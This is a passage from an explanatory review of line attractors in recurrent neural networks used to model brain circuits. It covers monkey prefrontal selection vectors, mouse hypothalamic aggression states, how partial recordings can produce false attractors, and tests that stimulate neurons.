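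Yad and Nabila measured only the error after changing the weights, so it is unclear whether the ring survived. Tracing the ring in the changed networks would show whether it persisted with faster drift, as the theorem predicts, or broke up. They also tested only simple rate units that hold a heading, and did not run a planned experiment on networks that add up turns.

The test changes all the weights in the same direction, as a shift in temperature or in a brain-wide chemical signal might. Independent errors at individual synapses partly average out, so they may do less harm. Testing such errors at several sizes on the same networks would show how much of the fragility depends on the change being uniform.

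## Line attractors in networks that model brain circuits

Researchers have a wiring diagram for the fly's compass, but for most brain circuits they have only recordings from some of the neurons, so they use recurrent networks to work out what the circuit might be doing. Some train a network on an animal's task and compare its activity with the animal's neural activity. Others fit a model directly to the recordings and examine the model's dynamics. Both approaches have led to claims that a brain circuit contains a line attractor, but the claims from each can be wrong for different reasons.

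### Choosing between motion and colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a patch of moving dots. A cue indicated which to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The dots always carried both kinds of evidence, so the monkey had to add up the relevant kind and ignore the other.

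The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons, in and around an area of prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements. They recorded most of them in separate sessions. They averaged each response over trials of the same type and combined the averages into population states. They then used regression to find the directions within the first 12 principal components that best tracked the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context.

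During a trial the state moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion and colour also pushed it sideways, each in a direction that was the same in both contexts. The irrelevant evidence reached this area almost as strongly as the relevant evidence. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring moved the state further sideways than medium motion that it was using, yet the ignored motion had almost no effect on the choice. The brain therefore can't have filtered out the irrelevant motion before it reached this area.

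To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit received noisy motion and colour signals, which did not depend on the context, plus a signal indicating the context. The network had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. The researchers then searched for slow points with the motion and colour inputs off.

The slow points lay along one line in the motion context and along another line, elsewhere in the state space, in the colour context. At each slow point, one eigenvalue was close to 0 (the neutral value in continuous time) and the others were strongly negative. Each line had a stable fixed point at either end, one for each choice. The network added up the relevant evidence by moving its state along the line for the current context.

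### The selection vector

A pulse of motion initially moved the state about as far along the line in the colour context as in the motion context. After the pulse ended, the state moved further along the line while relaxing back onto it in the motion context, but returned to roughly where it had started in the colour context.

A system with three variables can do the same. Let x be the position along the line, and let y and z be displacements off it. In the motion context,

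dx/dt = ½(y − z), dy/dt = −y, dz/dt = −z.

Every state with y = z = 0 is a fixed point, and a displaced state (x, y, z) relaxes to the fixed point at x + ½y − ½z. Suppose a motion pulse adds (1, 2, 0) to the state and a colour pulse adds (1, 0, 2). Both initially move x by 1. After relaxation, the motion pulse has moved x by 2 and the colour pulse has produced no net change in x. In the colour context the coupling reverses, so that dx/dt = ½(z − y), and the colour pulse moves x by 2 while the motion pulse produces no net change.

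The vector (1, ½, −½) determines the lasting effect of any push in the motion context. It is the left eigenvector for the neutral eigenvalue. In the sentiment classifiers, the same eigenvector determined how each word changed the memory. Mante and colleagues call it the selection vector. In their network, it was perpendicular to the irrelevant input at every slow point and strongly aligned with the relevant one. In the small example, the eigenvalues (0, −1 and −1) and the direction of the line are the same in both contexts, so they do not show which input the network will store.

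The trained network can have two selection vectors, whereas a linear network with fixed weights has only one for its line. The trained network's units are nonlinear, so its Jacobian depends on its state, and the context signal moves the state to a region where the Jacobian is different.

### What the monkey data support

The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, including the movement along a choice direction and the strong response to irrelevant evidence. One clear difference was that the sideways displacement faded before the dots disappeared in the monkeys but lasted as long as the input in the network. In one of the two monkeys, the colour signal closely resembled the choice signal, so the researchers could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal.

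The monkeys' responses also showed signs of imperfect integration, such as a general drift towards one choice. Mante and colleagues trained two more networks to see whether such imperfections were compatible with their mechanism.

| Network | Training | Slow points in each context |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct choice at the end of the trial | A line between two stable points |
| With urgency | Reproduce, at every moment, a total that also drifts towards one choice | A curve along which the state drifts to one stable point |
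| With instability | Strong evidence only, and no internal noise | A saddle between two stable points |

Only the original network has an approximate line attractor. The evidence given to the network with instability was so clear that adding it up over time was hardly necessary, and training produced a threshold instead of a memory. But all three networks use a selection vector to choose the relevant input. The recordings therefore support selection within prefrontal cortex more strongly than they support a line attractor there. Mante and colleagues also say that near-perfect integration is not a core feature of their mechanism.

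In later work on the same task, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that the population state rotates after a phase of linear accumulation. A single line attractor does not explain this rotation.

The role of the selection vector is also uncertain. If i is the input's push and s the selection vector, the lasting movement along the line is s · i, which can differ between contexts because s changes or because i changes. The change in i may be too small to notice. If s = (1, 10), for example, a change of 0.1 in the second component of i changes s · i by 1. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms that performed equally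 well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed subtly. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses the formula s · i to describe the whole range of possible solutions, and research with rats suggests that different individuals use different solutions. According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, existing recordings cannot distinguish a changed selection vector from a changed input.

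### Thousands of networks on the same tasks

Comparing a brain with one trained network does not show whether a different network would have led to a different conclusion. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* tested how much the choice of network matters, using plain networks, update-gate networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The researchers combined these four designs with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of the penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks for each task.

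The tasks were the three-input flip-flop, generating sine waves, and a version of context-dependent integration. In the integration task, the network received two streams of noise for 30 steps and had to output the running total of the stream selected by a context signal. The researchers compared the trained networks in two ways.

To compare geometry, they gave two networks the same inputs and kept the principal components that held about 95% of each network's variance. They then looked for the linear combinations of each network's components that correlated most strongly with the other's, and defined the distance between the networks as 1 minus the average correlation. By this measure, networks clustered by design and activation function. In one comparison, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other than to tanh networks, although the untrained networks could not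 do the task. High similarity on such a measure is therefore poor evidence that a network computes the way a brain does.

To compare how the fixed points were arranged, they turned each flip-flop network into a graph. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and counted how often it ended at each of the others. These graphs were very similar across designs. For the integration task, they built the graphs by joining neighbouring slow points instead. All designs had approximate line attractors, and the graphs clustered by activation function but not strongly by design.

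The linear dynamics near the lines differed in that plain networks integrated their input with a single mode whose eigenvalue was 1, whereas gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over more modes. The researchers measured this by removing modes one at a time, smallest eigenvalue first, and checking how well the rest integrated a pulse of size 1.

The networks' similar fixed points are a reason to expect a similar arrangement in a brain that does the same task, but this reasoning has gaps. A graph of neighbouring slow points shows that they lie along a curve, but not how long the state stays at each one, and 30 steps is a short test of memory. The method also requires the networks to have equal numbers of fixed points. For the flip-flop task, the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that did not match, but the number of fixed points varied widely in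 the angle-memory networks of Ságodi and colleagues.

A larger problem is that all 2,880 networks for a given task were trained on the same kind of trial. When Mante and colleagues changed their network's training but not its design, the line attractor disappeared. The arrangement of fixed points may therefore depend less on the network's design than on details such as the amount of noise and the strength of the evidence. An experimenter knows these details for a trained network but can only guess what an animal's brain has adapted to.

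### A slow dimension in the mouse hypothalamus

Fitting a model to recordings avoids the need to guess the task. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, did this for a part of the mouse hypothalamus that can trigger attacks. They recorded from male mice that met an intruder, using calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when active. Few of the neurons responded specifically to attacking, so they looked for a signal in the whole population.

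Their model was a recurrent switching linear dynamical system. It summarises the recorded activity by a few hidden variables, x, and divides time into a small number of regimes. Within regime k the hidden variables follow a linear rule,

x(t+1) = Aₖ x(t) + input + constant + noise,

and the chance of switching to another regime depends on x. The researchers chose the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance, which had seven or eight hidden variables and three or four regimes. In the regime in which most attacks occurred, one dimension had an estimated time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than any other. (The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of more than 50 seconds.)

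This slow dimension accounted for about 20% of the variance, and about 20% of the neurons contributed to it. Its average value on a normalised scale was 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. Across 14 mice, the time constant was longer in those that spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77).

Nair and colleagues tested for a line attractor with the score log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and took any value above zero as a sign of one. But τ₁ is the longer of the two, so the score is above zero whenever they differ. A score of 1 means only that the slowest mode lasts twice as long as the next. The comparison with a neighbouring region that controls mating is more informative. Scores there were close to zero, and activity rotated during mating instead of ramping up.

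With a time constant of 100 seconds, activity falls to 82% of its initial value after 20 seconds and to 5% after five minutes, roughly the length of an encounter. The fitted model therefore has a leaky line, as Nair and colleagues describe it, not a continuum of fixed points. They also say that a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons directly, because the slow activity might come from another region.

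### How a partial recording creates a false attractor

A model fitted to a circuit's activity can contain a line attractor that the circuit lacks, even when the circuit receives no input from other regions. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two simulated circuits, whose true dynamics were known. One, with 500 neurons, was an approximate line attractor with a leading eigenvalue of 0.999 (where 1 is neutral, as in the linear integrator). The other was a feedforward chain, which has no line attractor. Both could add up an input. The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line attractor score above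 6, which means their slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next.

A feedforward chain, like the one Bordelon and colleagues constructed, has no slow mode and holds a signal by passing it from unit to unit. If a pulse enters the first of 100 units, the summed activity stays almost constant for about 80 times a unit's time constant. It has halved by about 100 time constants and is nearly gone by 130, when the signal has left the last unit. The weights need less precise tuning than those of a line attractor, because no feedback loop has to balance the leak.

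The smallest case of the error has one recorded unit, the last in the chain. Every unit receives its own noise. Each stage smooths out the fast fluctuations it receives and adds its own slow ones, so activity at the end of a long chain varies slowly. Suppose someone who sees only this unit fits the model

τ dx/dt = −x + ax + noise,

with no other units. In the real circuit, the input comes from the unit before it, whose activity is almost the same as its own. The fit attributes this input to the unit itself and gives it a strong self-connection a. For unlimited data, Qian and colleagues' formula reduces in this case to a = C/V, where V is the variance of the recorded unit and C is its covariance with the unit that drives it. Working this out for different lengths gives:

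| Units in the chain | Actual time constant of each unit | Fitted self-connection a | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.97 | 36 |

The fitted time constant grows roughly as 2√(D/π) for a chain of D units. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the fit has no other way to produce slow activity. Recording several neighbouring units gives a similar result. Qian and colleagues proved that, as the chain grows, the fit recovers the connections between the recorded units correctly but gives the recorded unit furthest upstream a false self-connection that approaches 1. The fitted model then has one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest near 0, as a line attractor would.

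The error also occurs in networks with low-rank weights whose eigenvalues are all 0, in which a few patterns of activity feed into other patterns but not back into themselves. A model fitted to 5% of the neurons contained a false line attractor when the network's weights had rank two and a false plane attractor when they had rank three. With tanh units, the fitted models sometimes had limit cycles or fixed points that the circuit did not have. Four fitting methods had this problem, and adding hidden units to stand for the missing neurons did not remove it.

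These circuits are all non-normal, meaning the eigenvectors of their weights are not at right angles to one another. If the weights are symmetric, which makes the eigenvectors perpendicular, a partial recording never makes the slowest mode look slower than it is. A real approximate line attractor in a symmetric network also remains visible in a partial recording. If its eigenvalue is 1 − ε and the recording covers a fraction f of the neurons, the fitted eigenvalue is lower than the true one by an amount of order ε/f, which is about 0.02 for ε = 0.001 and f = 5%.

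The method therefore rarely misses a line attractor but can find one where there is none, so in the mouse data the absence of a slow dimension in the mating region is more informative than its presence in the aggression region. Researchers usually choose the model with the fewest hidden variables, which makes false positives more likely because it also favors models that explain slow activity by large eigenvalues.

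This doesn't mean that the hypothalamus contains a chain. A memory of 100 seconds would need about 1,000 stages if each had a time constant of 0.1 seconds, but only about five if the stages used slow chemical signals that last 20 seconds.

### Pushing the activity of real neurons

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested directly for a line attractor. Mice whose heads are fixed under a microscope cannot fight, but the same hypothalamic neurons are active when a mouse watches others fight. The researchers imaged these neurons while the mice watched and fitted a switching linear model to the activity. They used the model to identify the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension and those that contributed most to a fast one. After removing the fighting mice, they used focused light to activate five chosen neurons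 at a time, in 2-second pulses with 20-second gaps.

In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension rose with each pulse to the slow-dimension neurons and did not return to its starting level between pulses. In seven mice, pulses to the fast-dimension neurons caused responses that quickly died away. When the researchers moved the state along the line and then activated the fast-dimension neurons, the state returned to its new position, not the original one. Activating neurons outside both groups had no appreciable effect on either dimension.

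The summed activity stopped growing after the third pulse, which the leak alone would not explain. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of the activity remains after the 20 seconds between pulses, so the effect of equal pulses should level off at about 5.5 times that of one pulse, and three pulses should reach only 2.5 times. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the growth stopped because the line has a finite length.

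Stimulating a few neurons in the hypothalamus was enough to produce slow activity, so the hypothalamus does not merely inherit this activity from elsewhere. Neurons that the light did not target also accumulated activity, so the memory isn't confined to the stimulated cells. In single-neuron tests, one neuron clearly influenced the other in about 36% of pairs of slow-dimension neurons. Across eight mice, the strength of this influence was closely related to the time constant of the fitted line (r² = 0.87).

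The results do not rule out a feedforward chain as clearly. In any linear network the effects of separate pushes simply add, so pulses to the early part of a chain would also accumulate until the signal reached the end. A push to a separate group of fast neurons would die away and leave the slow activity where it was. A chain and a line attractor should differ in other ways:

- On a line attractor the slow-dimension neurons keep the same relative activity as the memory fades. In a chain, they become active one after another.
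- On a line attractor, stimulating different groups of slow-dimension neurons should leave traces that fade at the same rate. In a chain, the trace is shorter if the stimulated neurons are nearer the end.
- Feedback requires influence to travel in loops, while influence along a chain goes only one way.

Qian and colleagues, whose study appeared after the mouse experiment, consider it an open question how precisely stimulation must target neurons to tell the two circuits apart.

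The mechanism that Vinograd and colleagues propose also differs from those in most line attractor models. In simulations, networks with ordinary fast synapses, whose signals last 0.1 seconds, could not produce the observed time constants of 50 to 200 seconds at the measured density of connections. Networks with signals lasting about 20 seconds could, provided that they also had strong, fast inhibition. Slow signals greatly reduce the need for fine-tuning. A one-unit memory has a time constant of T/(1 − w), so reaching 100 seconds requires a feedback strength w of 0.8 if T is 20 seconds, but 0.999 if T is 0.1 seconds. Reducing w by 1% shortens the memory to 96 seconds in the slow network and 9 seconds in the fast one. The slow network is a leaky integrator that extends the time constant of its synapses only fivefold.

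Other experiments used less selective stimulation. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) briefly suppressed the corresponding neurons in female mice when activity was at several positions along the inferred line. Activity returned to the nearest resting point on the line. For a group of cells in the habenula that respond to reward, *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* predicted that a push in a random direction should leave almost no lasting trace, because it is nearly perpendicular to the selection vector. This is a weak test of a line attractor, since a single stable point would also erase the push.

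### Adding wiring and interventions

Since Qian and colleagues' study, researchers have mostly confirmed the problem and looked for extra information that would solve it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) derives how the error in a reconstructed system depends on the number of recorded neurons. It concludes that very sparse recordings can give large errors, even in an ideal case where the experimenter knows how each recorded neuron relates to the hidden variables. Larger recordings would reduce that error, but in a chain they would have to include most of the stages to remove the false self-connection.

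Knowing the wiring may help more. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model fitted the activity using recurrent connections within the second population that the circuit does not have, the same mistake as the false self-connection in the chain. The model also oscillated after a disturbance, while the circuit did not. When the researchers supplied a list of which neurons in the first population connect to which in the second, without the strengths, the fitted model recovered the sign and pattern of the connections and closely followed the circuit's response to a disturbance. The researchers had access to both populations in this example, and a wiring list alone cannot supply the activity of unrecorded neurons.

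Stimulation can also be used in fitting the model. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of choosing which neurons to stimulate in simulated non-normal networks of 100 neurons, including cases where the experimenter can reach only some of them. It assumes that recording and stimulation reach the same combinations of neurons, which was broadly true of the mouse experiment. Under this assumption, the unrecorded stages of a chain would also go unstimulated.

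*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data that include stimulation determine the hidden dynamics up to an affine change of coordinates. Such a change can shift, stretch or rotate the hidden state but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a line attractor in the fitted model would also be one in the circuit. One condition is that the recorded channels together determine the hidden state uniquely. Recordings of 25 neurons from a chain of 500 don't meet this condition, because many different states of the chain produce the same 25 values.
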